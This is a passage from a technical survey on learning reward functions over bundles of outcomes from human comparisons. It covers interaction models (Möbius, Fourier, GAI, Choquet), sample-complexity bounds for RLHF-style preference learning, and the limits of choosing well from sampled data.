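This method fails if non-zero terms cancel out. Wendler and colleagues prove that cancellation has probability zero if the terms are independent draws from continuous distributions, but perfect substitutes violate that assumption. Suppose the only outcomes are the tablet and the laptop. The terms that involve the tablet are 2 and −2, so their total is zero. The method would drop both terms and assign a value of zero to a tablet on its own. Wendler and colleagues also have a version for a larger class of rewards, which needs up to about n times as many queries.

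### Sparse rewards from comparisons

Comparisons do not provide the totals that this method splits. If people report ties reliably, a comparison can show whether removing A from the full bundle changes the reward. But the total for the terms that involve both A and B combines the rewards of four bundles, and no comparison of two bundles can show whether that total is zero.

In principle, a modest number of comparisons would still be enough. Suppose at most k Fourier coefficients are non-zero and the learner has a list of P groups to which they could belong. Balcan and colleagues rely on a known result that the VC dimension of the linear rules is then on the order of k log P. The result also applies to Möbius terms. For 30 non-zero terms among 20 outcomes, this compares with learning a weight for every group on the list as follows:

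| Groups on the list | Weights, if all are free | k log2 P, for 30 non-zero terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to pairs | 210 | about 230 |
| Up to triples | 1,350 | about 310 |
| All groups | 1,048,575 | 600 |

Assuming that there are few interactions therefore doesn't reduce the number of comparisons needed when the learner already knows that interactions are limited to pairs, but it reduces the number greatly when they could be of any size. But the computing time in Balcan and colleagues' theorem grows as P raised to a power proportional to k. There are about 4 × 10^53 ways to choose ten interactions from all the groups of two or more outcomes. A learner can avoid searching through these choices by fitting a weight for every group on the list, but then it needs as many comparisons as if all the terms could be non-zero. The method above, which uses value queries, needs neither a long search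 nor many answers.

Comparisons also don't fully determine the reward itself. A learner that chooses the reward with the fewest interactions that fits the ranking may not recover the person's own reward. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, it would choose an additive reward even though A and B are complements.

Several rewards may also tie for simplest. Suppose A, B and C are worth 4, 3 and 10, and B and C together add another 2. The ranking from worst to best is then the empty bundle, B, A, A with B, C, A with C, B with C, and all three. The ranking stays the same if we drop that bonus and instead subtract 2 whenever A and C occur together. No additive reward can produce this ranking, because A ranks above B but B with C ranks above A with C. Both rewards use four numbers, but the only interaction in the first is that B and C are complements, while the only one in the second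 is that A and C are substitutes.

Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2022), in *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences*, handle this ambiguity with a learner that sometimes declines to predict. It looks for the simplest collections of groups that can explain the answers so far, and predicts a comparison only if all rewards that use one of those collections and fit the answers give the same result. Suppose someone has ranked four outcomes D, C, B, A from best to worst. Values of 5, 3, 2 and 1 would make A with D better than B with C, but values of 5, 4, 3 and 1 would make it worse, so the learner makes no prediction for that pair. As long as the same groups can explain the answers, further answers can add predictions but never reverse one.

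### Groups of attributes with their own tables

Many choices involve attributes with more than two possible values. Herin, Perny and Sokolovska (2024), in *Learning GAI-Decomposable Utility Models for Multiattribute Decision Making*, describe a car buyer who likes red for a Ferrari but blue for a Porsche, and prefers black seats in a red car but white seats in a blue one. The make interacts with the body colour, and the body colour interacts with the seats. We can write the buyer's reward as

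r(make, body, seats) = u(make, body) + v(body, seats),

where u and v are tables with one entry for each combination. This is generalized additive independence, or GAI. The groups can overlap, as they do here in the body colour, and each group can have any pattern of interactions within its table. With three makes, three body colours and two seat colours, the two tables have 11 free numbers, compared with 17 if all three attributes could interact.

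Peter Fishburn introduced the model in 1967 and showed when it holds. A person must be indifferent between any two gambles that give the same chances for every combination within each group. Suppose one group is a car's make and body colour, and the other is its body colour and seat colour. A buyer should then be indifferent between a coin toss for a red Ferrari with black seats or a red Porsche with white seats, and a coin toss for a red Ferrari with white seats or a red Porsche with black seats, because both tosses give the same chances for each combination within the two groups.

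Checking this condition directly would take a lot of work for a large model. Fahiem Bacchus and Adam Grove, who named the model in 1995, derived it from simpler conditions. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) explains that each of these conditions concerns only two overlapping sets of attributes. For the car, the condition is that make and seat colour do not interact once the body colour is fixed. A designer can collect such statements and use them to work out the groups.

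Even when the groups are known, filling in their tables is hard because different entries can give every car the same value. For example, adding 5 to every red entry in the first table and subtracting 5 from every red entry in the second leaves every car's value unchanged. But a red Porsche may then have a higher number in the first table than a blue one, although the buyer prefers blue. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Darius Braziunas and Craig Boutilier, 2007) describes this as utility that can "flow" between tables through shared attributes. An entry in one table therefore has no meaning on its own, and a question about it has no definite answer.

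Fishburn's work contains a remedy. We choose a reference car, such as a blue Porsche with white seats. The value of any car is then

r(make, body, white) + r(Porsche, body, seats) − r(Porsche, body, white).

Every number in this formula is the value of an actual car, so a person can answer questions about it. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2005) bases its elicitation methods on this formula. Most of the questions concern one group at a time, with the attributes that overlap or interact with it held at their reference values. A few questions about complete alternatives then put the tables on a common scale. *Preference Elicitation and Generalized Additive Utility* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2006) still describes elicitation as much more complex than for an additive model.

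For yes-or-no outcomes, a GAI model allows any interaction among outcomes in the same group. Its number of free parameters depends mainly on the size of the largest group, because a group of g outcomes has 2^g combinations. Five separate groups of four outcomes have 75 free parameters in total, while two separate groups of ten have 2,046.

### The 2-additive Choquet integral

Tables also become large when attributes have many levels. With 20 attributes at five levels each, a GAI model that includes every pair has 3,120 free numbers. The 2-additive Choquet integral needs only 210, because it assumes that all interactions have the same shape. Each attribute i has a level x_i between 0 and 1, and the reward is

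the sum of m(i) x_i over all attributes, plus the sum of m(i, j) min(x_i, x_j) over all pairs.

A pair's interaction is multiplied by the lower of its two levels. Using the terms from the earlier example, a half-quality tablet and a full-quality pen are worth 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. When every level is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary reward with single values and pairs.

The model has n(n + 1)/2 parameters, or one fewer if we fix the reward of an alternative with every attribute at its maximum. To keep the number this small, the model requires levels to be comparable across attributes. The formula depends on whether the tablet or the pen is at the lower level, and that comparison means little if the two scales are arbitrary.

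Choquet models normally assume that adding an outcome never makes a bundle worse. For 20 outcomes, checking this in general means checking what each outcome adds to every bundle without it, which is more than ten million conditions. If outcomes interact only in pairs, 20 conditions are enough, one for each outcome. The outcome's own term must be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of its negative interactions. The laptop meets its condition because its own term is 2 and its only negative interaction is −2.

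A reward that passes is a sum of features with no negative weights, where each feature is for having A, having both A and B, or having at least one of A and B. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) proves a similar result for attributes with more levels. If more is never worse in a GAI model with groups of at most two attributes, we can write the model as a sum of tables that each have this property. A learner can then enforce the assumption one table at a time.

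### Learning the groups from data

The methods of Braziunas and Boutilier assume the groups are known, and those of Bigot and colleagues assume a known cap, but the method of Herin and colleagues assumes neither. It considers every possible group and fits a function for each, penalizing the total weight of the groups so that most weights become zero. It also requires each group's function to average zero over any of its attributes, which makes the answer unique because utility can't be moved from one group to another.

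One of their simulations shows how capping the size of interacting groups can increase error. The reward was the sum of six attributes, each with levels between 0 and 1, plus 1,000 times their product. With 70 noisy ratings, their method had an average error of 0.0065 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.038 for an additive model and between 0.046 and 0.056 for models with all groups of up to two, three or four attributes. The models with these higher caps did worse than the additive model because they had more terms to estimate but still left out the product of all six attributes.

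This simulation made a large interaction easier to find. The product dominated the reward, and the learner saw ratings, which contain more information than comparisons. The attributes also had intermediate levels, so the product changed a little whenever any attribute did. If the attributes had been yes-or-no outcomes, only one bundle in 64 would have contained all six, and about a third of random samples of 70 bundles would have contained no such bundle.

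Another simulation used ten attributes, 140 ratings, and hidden rewards that were sums of ten randomly generated terms. When each term involved at most one attribute, the method found no false groups. When terms could involve up to four attributes, about 20% of the groups it found were not part of the true reward, and its error in predicting ratings was roughly three times as large.

Herin, Perny and Sokolovska also report advantages over a fixed cap in a separate article on Choquet integrals, where they again let the data determine which terms to keep. *Learning GAI-Decomposable Utility Models* states that the method could easily use comparisons, but all of its tests use ratings. The method has to consider 63 groups for six attributes and more than a million for 20. Herin and colleagues suggest limiting group size to make larger problems manageable, which would bring back the cap they set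 out to avoid.

### Twenty outcomes and a machine with ten parts

Suppose each of 20 outcomes is worth 1, and 10 of them are the parts of a machine that adds another 30 when complete. Someone who can have 10 outcomes should choose the 10 parts, which are worth 40, because every other choice of 10 is worth only 10.

A reward model with interactions capped at two, three or even nine outcomes cannot capture this. If a model with a cap of nine gives the correct value of 10 to every other bundle of ten, it must also give 10 to the complete machine. This is because the learned reward, averaged over all bundles of ten with a given number of parts, is a polynomial of degree at most nine in that number. The average equals 10 at ten points, from no parts to nine, so it must also equal 10 at ten parts, where the only bundle is the complete machine. A cap of nine fails even though it allows 431,909 free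 parameters.

A capped model can value the machine correctly only by getting other bundles wrong. If it divides the extra 30 equally among the 45 pairs of parts, it adds 24 for any nine parts, when it should add nothing. If it instead subtracts 24 for each part and adds 6 for each pair, it correctly adds 30 for ten parts and nothing for nine, but it subtracts 60 for four or five parts.

The table shows how the restrictions compare. The comparisons are for an error of 5% with 99% confidence and leave out a constant factor.

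| Restriction, for 20 outcomes | VC dimension | Random comparisons | Can it represent the machine? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | 20 | 490 | No |
| Five known groups of four | 75 | 1,600 | No |
| Pairs, or 2-additive Choquet | 210 | 4,300 | No |
| Triples | 1,350 | 27,000 | No |
| One known group of ten, other outcomes separate | 1,033 | 21,000 | Yes, if the group is the machine |
| 30 non-zero Möbius terms, groups unknown | about 600 | 12,000 | Yes |

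A Möbius expansion of this reward needs only 21 terms. The Fourier expansion spreads the machine's value over more than a thousand coefficients, changing each by only 0.03. A learner that kept only the 30 largest Fourier coefficients would keep the values of single outcomes but lose most of the machine's value.

Even a learner with the right expansion may never find the machine from random comparisons. Only one random bundle in 1,024 contains all ten parts, and such a bundle usually has more outcomes than the alternative, so an additive reward predicts the answer correctly anyway. Only about one random comparison in 10,000 contradicts an additive reward of 1 per outcome. The 12,000 comparisons in the table would contain about one such answer, and a learner allowed a 5% error could ignore it.

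With value queries, Wendler and colleagues' method would need at most 348 answers. It would also detect the machine immediately, because removing any part from the full bundle lowers its value by 31. Well-chosen comparisons can use the same fact. A person who has all 20 outcomes would rather lose two that are not parts than lose one part, but if the same person had none, they would rather gain those two than that part. No additive reward fits both answers, so two questions can reveal an interaction that thousands of random ones would probably miss.

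## How noise and the choice of questions change the count

Under the Bradley-Terry model, one of the two questions that reveal the ten-part machine is much more prone to error than the other. For someone who has all 20 outcomes, losing a part lowers the total value by 31 and losing two other outcomes lowers it by 2, so the model predicts the expected answer practically every time. That falls to 73% for someone who has none of the outcomes, because gaining a part is worth 1 and gaining two other outcomes is worth 2. Asking this second question 11 times and taking the majority answer gives the right result 95% of the time if the answers are independent. People tend to repeat themselves, so a learner would do better to vary the parts and the other outcomes it asks about.

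Repeating every question would waste answers, because different questions share parameters. Maximum-likelihood estimation uses all the answers together.

### Fitting a reward to noisy answers

As before, the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as one for each group of outcomes that may interact, and fitting it is a logistic regression. If x is the features of the chosen bundle minus those of the rejected one, the fitted weights θ maximize

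the sum over all comparisons of ln(1 / (1 + e^−θ·x)),

where θ·x is the difference in reward that the weights imply.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of this estimate. Take the estimated difference in reward for each pair in the data, subtract the true difference, square the result and average over the pairs. If the n comparisons involve every feature independently, then with probability at least 1 − δ this average is at most

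C (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ² n),

where C is an unspecified constant and γ depends on the range of rewards. If R is the largest difference in reward that the learner allows between two bundles,

γ = 1 / (2 + e^R + e^−R).

(The lemma prints half this range in the exponent, but the proof uses all of it.)

The proof bounds the distance between the true weights and the weights that minimize the negative log-likelihood. At the true weights, the slope of the negative log-likelihood comes only from noise in the answers, and its size is about √(d/n). The curvature is at least γ, which is the slope of the logistic curve for the most unequal pair allowed. When the slope at the true weights is small relative to the curvature, the minimum is close to them.

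The factor 1/γ² in this bound grows very quickly with the range. It is about 91 for a range of 2, about 3,200 for a range of 4, and about 200 billion for a range of 13, as in the example where A and B are worth 10 together and C adds 3. The bound is very pessimistic because the proof treats every comparison as if it were between the best and the worst bundle. With plenty of data, standard statistical theory gives an average squared error of about d/n divided by a typical value of p(1 − p), where p is the chance of choosing the first bundle.

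If most answers are close to 50–50, p(1 − p) is about 1/4 and the average squared error is about 4d/n. For 20 outcomes, this gives the following numbers of comparisons.

| Highest order of interaction | Features | Typical error of 0.5 | Typical error of 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (additive) | 20 | 320 | 1,280 |
| 2 (pairs) | 210 | 3,360 | 13,440 |
| 3 (triples) | 1,350 | 21,600 | 86,400 |

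An error of 0.5 can turn a true probability of 50% into a predicted 62%. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, whereas halving the share of wrong predictions in the noiseless case takes only about twice as many.

Interaction features can also make γ smaller by widening the range of possible rewards. Zhu and colleagues limit the lengths of the weight and feature vectors, which limits the reward only indirectly. For the bundle of all 20 outcomes, the feature vector has length √20 (about 4.5) without interactions and √210 (about 14.5) with pairwise interactions, so the same limit on the weights allows a range of rewards more than three times as wide. If the range of rewards is known, limiting the rewards directly can avoid this.

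### Which bundles people compared

The bound applies only to the pairs in the data, so a learner with a small error on those pairs may still have a large error on others. For example, if people compare only single outcomes, interaction terms don't affect their answers, so the learner can predict every gap in the data well and still get every interaction wrong.

Zhu and colleagues describe coverage with the matrix

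Σ = the average of x xᵀ over all comparisons.

The matrix's diagonal entries measure how much each feature differs between the bundles people compared, and its other entries show which features tend to differ together. If a yes-or-no feature differs in only 1% of comparisons and is uncorrelated with the others, the error in its weight can be ten times the typical error given by the bound.

Random data covers higher-order interactions less well. If each outcome has a 50% chance of being in a bundle, a single outcome differs between two bundles in half of comparisons. The feature for a pair differs in 3/8 of comparisons, the feature for a triple in 7/32, and the feature for a group of ten in about 1/512. Including higher-order interactions therefore raises the number of comparisons needed, both because there are more features to learn and because each added feature differs less often.

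A learner that chooses its questions can fill gaps in what earlier comparisons cover. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking next about the pair whose feature difference x is least covered by those comparisons, meaning the pair with the largest xᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹x for some small λ. A pair that differs in the A–B feature gets a high score if no earlier pair differed in it. Poor coverage can also lead to bad decisions, so they propose a cautious decision rule that marks down options the data cover poorly.

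### When most weights are zero

Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, consider rewards in which only k of the d weights are non-zero and the learner doesn't know which. They prove that the best achievable average squared error is of the order of

(k/n) log(d/k),

compared with d/n when all the weights may matter. The logarithm is the price of finding the right features. The rate is the same as in sparse regression on numerical measurements, even though a comparison gives at most one bit.

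Ignoring constants, we can compare d with k ln(d/k) for 20 outcomes.

| Features | All weights free | 10 non-zero weights | 30 non-zero weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 210 (up to pairs) | 210 | 30 | 58 |
| 1,350 (up to triples) | 1,350 | 49 | 114 |

Having only ten non-zero weights cuts the number of comparisons needed by a factor of about 7 for pairs and 28 for triples, but it also means that at least half of the 20 outcomes have no value on their own. A person who values all 20 outcomes and has ten interactions between them has 30 non-zero weights, which lowers the factors to about 3.6 and 12.

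The constants in the proof are too large for planning a survey. Yao and colleagues give values for the case where two bundles never differ in reward by more than 1. With 210 features, ten non-zero weights and 99% confidence, their upper bound on the average squared error falls below 1 only after about 45,000 comparisons. Predicting that every gap is zero would give an error of at most 1 without any data.

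The method behind this bound fits every possible set of k features and keeps the best. Choosing ten features from 210 gives about 3.7 × 10^16 sets. A practical alternative is to add a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Yao and colleagues prove that the average squared error with this penalty is at most of the order of √(k log d / n) in general, and k log d / n if the data meet a further condition. Halving the bound takes four times as much data at the slower rate and twice as much at the faster one.

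The faster rate requires that different weights lead to noticeably different rewards. If an error in the weights falls mainly on k or fewer features, the average squared error it causes in the reward gaps must be at least half the sum of the squared errors in the weights. One way to guarantee this is to make the features almost uncorrelated. For k = 10, the version of this requirement that Yao and colleagues mention allows no correlation above 1/320, or about 0.003.

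Interaction features are far from meeting this condition. In random bundles, having A has a correlation of 0.58 with having both A and B, since a bundle can't have both without having A. Having A with B and having A with C have a correlation of 0.33. Even with the features rescaled to equal variance, raising A's weight and lowering the A–B weight by the same amount produces only 0.42 times the required sum of squares, and the condition demands at least half. A weaker condition would still give the faster rate, but with a worse constant. In practice, the learner may attribute part of an interaction to one of its members.

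The Fourier features from the previous section avoid the problem because they are uncorrelated when every bundle is equally likely. If all the single outcomes already have non-zero weights, switching to these features doesn't increase the number of non-zero weights needed for pairs. But a triple can also give non-zero weights to the three pairs it contains, so ten triples can add 40 non-zero weights, compared with ten in the Möbius expansion.

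In simulations with 100 features, Yao and colleagues found that the penalty reduced the error most when few weights were non-zero and when data were scarce. In reward models for language, the penalty improved accuracy on held-out comparisons by at least 3% when a frozen Llama model supplied 2,048 features, and by 0.9% when they trained the whole model. The frozen model used about 4.5% of the features after 800 comparisons and 7.5% after 3,200. Because the number of features used rose with the data, this is only weak evidence that few features matter.

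### Comparing like with like

A comparison gives the most information about the size of a reward gap when the two bundles have similar rewards. The information in one answer is proportional to p(1 − p), which falls quickly as the gap grows.

| Gap in reward | Better bundle chosen | p(1 − p) | Answers worth one at a gap of 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
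| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 14 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 101 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 5,500 |

Suppose one bundle is worth 8 and another 10. If a learner compares each with the empty bundle, people choose the first bundle 99.97% of the time and the second 99.995% of the time, so thousands of answers may show no difference between them. If the learner compares the two directly, people choose the better one 88% of the time.

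Some earlier methods for training language models collect comparisons during training, but the proved bounds on the number they need grow exponentially with the range of rewards. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Mingyu Chen, Yiding Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes this weakness to comparisons in which one response is almost certain to win. Some of these methods compare each new response with one from the original model. As the new model improves, it wins nearly every time, and the results no longer show how to improve it further.

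Their method trains against one reference model for a while, then makes the improved model the new reference and repeats. Suppose a response's reward exceeds the reference's by at most 1. They prove that it then falls short of the best response's reward by at most 20R times the difference between the two responses' chances of beating the reference, where R is the range of rewards. Without that limit, the factor can be about e^R. When R is 13, the factors are 260 and 442,000, but 20R is smaller than e^R only when R is above about 4.5. The total number of comparisons grows as a power of R. For bundles, the same reasoning favours comparing new candidates with the best bundle found so far, whereas several methods in earlier sections always compare them with the empty bundle.

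The closer two bundles are in value, though, the more comparisons it takes to find out which is better. Clear preferences help when the aim is to make a good choice. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) introduces a margin condition that describes how clear the preferences in a dataset are, and uses it to tighten a bound on the loss from choosing by the learned reward. Picking the worse of two nearly equal bundles loses little reward, but recovering the reward function requires learning how much every pair of bundles differs in reward.

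Asking people to rank several bundles at once also yields more information per question. A ranking of four bundles has 24 possible results and settles six pairs. Zhu and colleagues compare fitting a model of the whole ranking with splitting it into pairs and treating them as separate comparisons. Both methods recover the reward with enough data, but modeling the whole ranking is more efficient. In simulations with three features, its advantage was larger for rankings of nine than for rankings of four. They cite advice to ask people about no more than seven options at a time.

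### A reward that fits every preference

Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, study the demanding goal of finding a reward that agrees with a person's preferences over all possible sequences of actions. A reward that only identifies the best sequence can be wrong about sequences the learner is not expected to use, which becomes a problem when circumstances change.

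In their setting, a sequence has H steps, and its total reward is the sum of the rewards at each step. Each step has N options, which are combinations of a situation and an action. They prove that, with error-free answers, a learner that fixes all its questions in advance may need at least HN(N − 1)/2 comparisons. The lower bound is of the order of HN log2 N for a learner that adapts its questions, because such a learner can use earlier answers to sort the options at each step. With one step and 20 options, the first formula gives 190 and the second about 86.

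Drago and colleagues show that leaving out a single necessary comparison can cause an error in the recovered reward as large as the whole range of rewards. If the other answers do not determine which of two sequences is better, some rewards that fit those answers will rank the first sequence higher and others will rank the second higher.

An additive reward over bundles is a special case with one step for each outcome and two options at each step, include or leave out. For 20 outcomes, their first lower bound is only 20 comparisons. The number actually needed can be far higher, since Chevyrev and colleagues' additive rankings over 20 outcomes take at least 10,946. The lower bounds count only the comparisons needed to rank the options within each step, but the hard part of ranking bundles is weighing one group of outcomes against another.

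Drago and colleagues also assume that rewards add up over steps, because otherwise each of the N^H sequences must appear in at least one comparison. The number of comparisons then grows exponentially, as it does for bundles with unrestricted interactions. If the situation included a record of earlier outcomes, the reward for adding B could depend on whether A is present, but a full record of n outcomes has up to 2^n versions.

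With Bradley-Terry noise, the learner can measure the size of each reward gap, and N − 1 different comparisons per step are enough if it repeats them. The best choice is a chain that ranks the options by reward and compares each with the next. Suppose four options are worth 0, 2, 4 and 6. A chain in that order has gaps of 2, while a chain in the order 4, 0, 6, 2 has gaps of 4, 6 and 4. The bound on the number of answers is inversely proportional to the square of the smallest p(1 − p) in the chain, where p is the probability that a person prefers one option in a pair to the other. The bound is therefore about 1,800 times larger for the second chain.

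Because the learner doesn't know the right order at the start, Drago and colleagues give an algorithm that samples all pairs in turn and drops those unlikely to belong to a near-optimal chain. To learn the reward to within an error of ε, it needs on the order of N⁴H/(ε²V²) comparisons, ignoring logarithms, where V is the smallest p(1 − p) in the best chain. This matches their bound for a learner that knows the best chain from the start. In the Bradley-Terry model, the most informative questions are those people can barely answer, which they consider a possible drawback. An even split gives a precise measurement of the gap in reward in the model because errors follow an exact curve. If people answer near-ties by habit or at random, their answers don't measure the gap.

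### When people miss the difference

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates two reasons for an even split. A comparison may be hard because the options are nearly equal, or because an important difference is hard to notice. In Xing's model, the log odds of a choice are

η + βΔ,

where Δ is the difference in reward that the person would see after full consideration, β measures attention, and η is a default tendency, such as a preference for the first option. With β = 1 and η = 0, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

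One answer gives β²p(1 − p) of information about Δ, so halving attention means collecting about four times as many answers. With zero attention and no default tendency, the answers are perfectly random and reveal nothing about Δ. A learner that assumes the ordinary model would read them as evidence that the rewards are equal.

Choosing questions adaptively cannot make up for persistently low attention. Xing proves a limit on the total information that a sequence of questions can provide, even when each question depends on earlier answers. We can apply this limit to a learner that must identify which ten of 210 features matter, when every set of ten is equally likely and no comparison involves a gap of more than 1. To be right half the time, the learner needs at least 40 answers when β is 1 and at least 590 when β is 1/4. The actual numbers may be much higher.

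Attention that varies between questions can also distort the fitted reward, however much data there is. Suppose three bundles have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People choose the first over each of the others 60% of the time, and the second over the third 88% of the time because that difference is much easier to see. The majority prefers the better bundle in every pair, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to an equal number of comparisons of each pair ranks the second bundle highest, because its large win over the third outweighs its narrow loss to the first.

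Large bundles seem likely to reduce attention, though Xing does not test this. If attention were inversely proportional to the number of outcomes a person must read, moving from bundles of two to bundles of 20 would multiply the number of answers needed by 100. But a question about small bundles tests fewer weights. With 20 outcomes and interactions up to pairs, a comparison of two random bundles depends on about 81 of the 210 weights on average, while a comparison of the bundle {A, B} with the bundle {C, D} depends on six. Which size is better depends on how quickly attention falls as bundles grow.

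If two bundles share most of their outcomes, a learner can reduce how much people have to read by describing the shared outcomes once and asking what they would add. This helps only if people still consider how the addition interacts with the shared outcomes. Asking only about small bundles is riskier, because it assumes that outcomes don't interact in larger groups.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If a single reward explains the votes, the log odds around any cycle of three or more models must add up to zero. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, the part of the log odds that no reward could explain made up 4.2% of the total, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The effect is small, and Xing acknowledges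 that pooling votes from different people and prompts can also make the sums differ from zero, without any lapse of attention.

### Human answers and environment steps

In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions to take by trying them in an environment, often millions of times. Asking a person to judge every attempt would be impractical. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show that a program can use an existing reward-based method while asking people only when necessary. Their procedure sits between the person and the learning method:

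1. Keep a set of all the reward functions that fit the answers so far.
2. When the learning method needs a reward for a sequence of actions, check whether the functions in the set roughly agree on how much better it is than a fixed reference sequence.
3. If they agree, supply that number without asking anyone.
4. If they disagree, ask a person to compare the sequence with the reference many times. Convert the share of wins into a difference in reward, and drop the functions that no longer fit.

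The number of environment steps is the same as for the reward-based method. The number of human answers depends on the class of rewards, the accuracy that the learning method needs and the smallest slope of the noise curve, and it does not grow with the number of environment steps. For a reward linear in d features, the bound on human answers is of order d², ignoring logarithms, because up to about d sequences trigger questions and each needs a number of repetitions proportional to d. Adding pairs to a model of 20 outcomes multiplies this bound by about 110, and adding triples multiplies it by about 41 again.

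The number of answers can still be large despite this independence. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the environment has N combinations of situation and action, and each attempt lasts H steps. Their bound on human answers is at least 16N/H times their bound on attempts, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The procedure is most useful when the environment is complicated but the reward is simple.

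The fixed reference is another weakness because it comes from a program that acts at random, so a well-trained program will usually beat it by a wide margin. The bound contains the inverse square of the smallest slope, and for Bradley-Terry noise this factor grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Mingyu Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by updating the reference.

Wang and colleagues also extend the procedure to rankings of K sequences, which can reduce the number of questions by a factor of up to about K. To get this saving, they put several copies of the same two sequences in one ranking and treat the results as independent, though they doubt that a person would rank the copies that way.

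### Neural networks

Many reward models are neural networks, which are not linear in their weights. The linear theory still applies if the learner freezes all but the last layer, because the earlier layers then compute a fixed list of features. Then d is the size of the last layer's input, and the features don't have to correspond to groups of outcomes.

When the whole network can change, Zhu and colleagues' bound includes an extra term that depends on how sharply the reward curves as the weights change, and this term does not shrink with more data. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Guoxi Chen, Xing Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the term and gives an error that falls as √(d/n), where d is now the number of weights in the network.

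The theorem requires the true weights to lie in a small enough region and the comparisons to cover every direction in which the weights could change. For each comparison, x in the matrix Σ becomes a vector of how much a small change in each weight would change the difference in reward. Each comparison covers only one direction, so there must be at least as many comparisons as weights. A network with a billion weights would need at least a billion comparisons, so the theorem cannot explain why large reward models learn from far smaller datasets.

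*Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) bounds the error in the difference in reward between any two options if the network is wide enough. This analysis is possible because very wide networks behave almost like linear models with fixed features. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) uses a neural network to choose which comparisons to ask for, based on the answers so far.

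The earlier counting limits still apply to a network that can represent any reward over 20 outcomes. It can learn from a few thousand comparisons only if its training favours rewards that resemble people's preferences. A network that tends towards smooth or nearly additive rewards may predict most comparisons from little data but still miss an interaction like the one in the ten-part machine.

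## Why good predictions may not yield good choices

The A, B, C example and the ten-part machine showed that a reward model can predict most comparisons correctly and still lead to a poor choice. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) proves that for some classes of rewards no learner can avoid this problem.

In this setting, the learner sees a polynomial number of random bundles with their exact rewards and then chooses up to k outcomes. It succeeds if the reward of its choice is at least a given share of the best possible reward. Computing time is unlimited, and the random bundles can come from any probability distribution.

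The result applies to coverage rewards. A learner can predict these almost perfectly from random bundles, but it can't reliably use those bundles to find a good choice. With n outcomes, no learner can guarantee a share of n^(−1/5+ε) of the best value from random bundles alone, for any ε above 0. This share falls towards zero as n grows. If the number of things to cover grows only polynomially with n, the proved limit is 2^(−c√log n) for some constant c, which also falls towards zero, but more slowly. By contrast, a learner that can ask for the value of any bundle can guarantee about 63% of the best value (a share of 1 − 1/e) with a greedy method, which repeatedly adds whichever outcome raises the reward most.

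### How the construction hides the best bundle

Balkanski and colleagues divide the outcomes into groups of k, plus a large set of masking outcomes. One group is good and the others are bad. The learner may be able to work out the groups from the data, but not which one is good.

Good and bad groups are worth the same as long as a bundle contains only a few of their outcomes. Balkanski and colleagues find suitable rewards by solving a system of linear equations, with one equation for each number of outcomes that must match. Matching only the first two gives these values:

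| Outcomes from one group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good group | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1,001 |
| Bad group | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4 |

In the good group and the bad groups, each single outcome has a Möbius term of 2 and each pair has a term of −1. The groups first differ in their triples, whose terms are 1 in the good group and 0.5 in a bad group.

With ten groups of 1,000 outcomes and a limit of 1,000 outcomes per bundle, the best bundle comes almost entirely from the good group and has a reward of 1,010. If every bundle in the data has at most two outcomes from each group, the data look the same whichever group is good. The learner then can't do better on average than by taking 100 outcomes from each group, which gives a reward of 137.

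The full proof matches the groups up to about log log n outcomes. Random bundles of up to roughly n^(3/5) outcomes almost never contain more than that many from any one group. For larger bundles, the proof uses the masking outcomes, each of which covers a small random share of everything the groups cover. A large bundle usually contains enough masking outcomes to cover all of it, so the bundle's reward doesn't depend on which group is good. Masking outcomes are a poor final choice because k of them cover very little.

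Comparisons between the same bundles would not help, because the learner already knows their values. The failure also does not depend on complements, since every coverage reward is submodular. However, the proof is asymptotic and gives no useful limit for 20 or 100 outcomes.

For some classes of reward function, the learner can still choose well. If random bundles include each outcome independently of the others, the learner can compare the average reward of bundles with and without each outcome, then choose the k outcomes with the largest differences. This is nearly optimal for additive rewards. For submodular rewards with curvature κ, it guarantees about (1 − κ)² of the best possible reward, which is 64% for a curvature of 0.2 and 25% for 0.5. A later method guarantees 69% and 40%, and no method can guarantee more.

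Balkanski and colleagues prove that when a bundle is worth only as much as its best single outcome, random bundles can give a learner enough information to choose optimally but not to recover the reward.

### Hidden complements

*Minimizing a Submodular Function from Samples* (Balkanski and Singer, 2017) proves a related result about finding the bundle with the lowest submodular cost. Reversing the sign of such a cost gives a reward in which no two outcomes interact negatively, so the result also applies to choosing among complements. A learner that can query the cost of any bundle can find the exact minimum in polynomial time.

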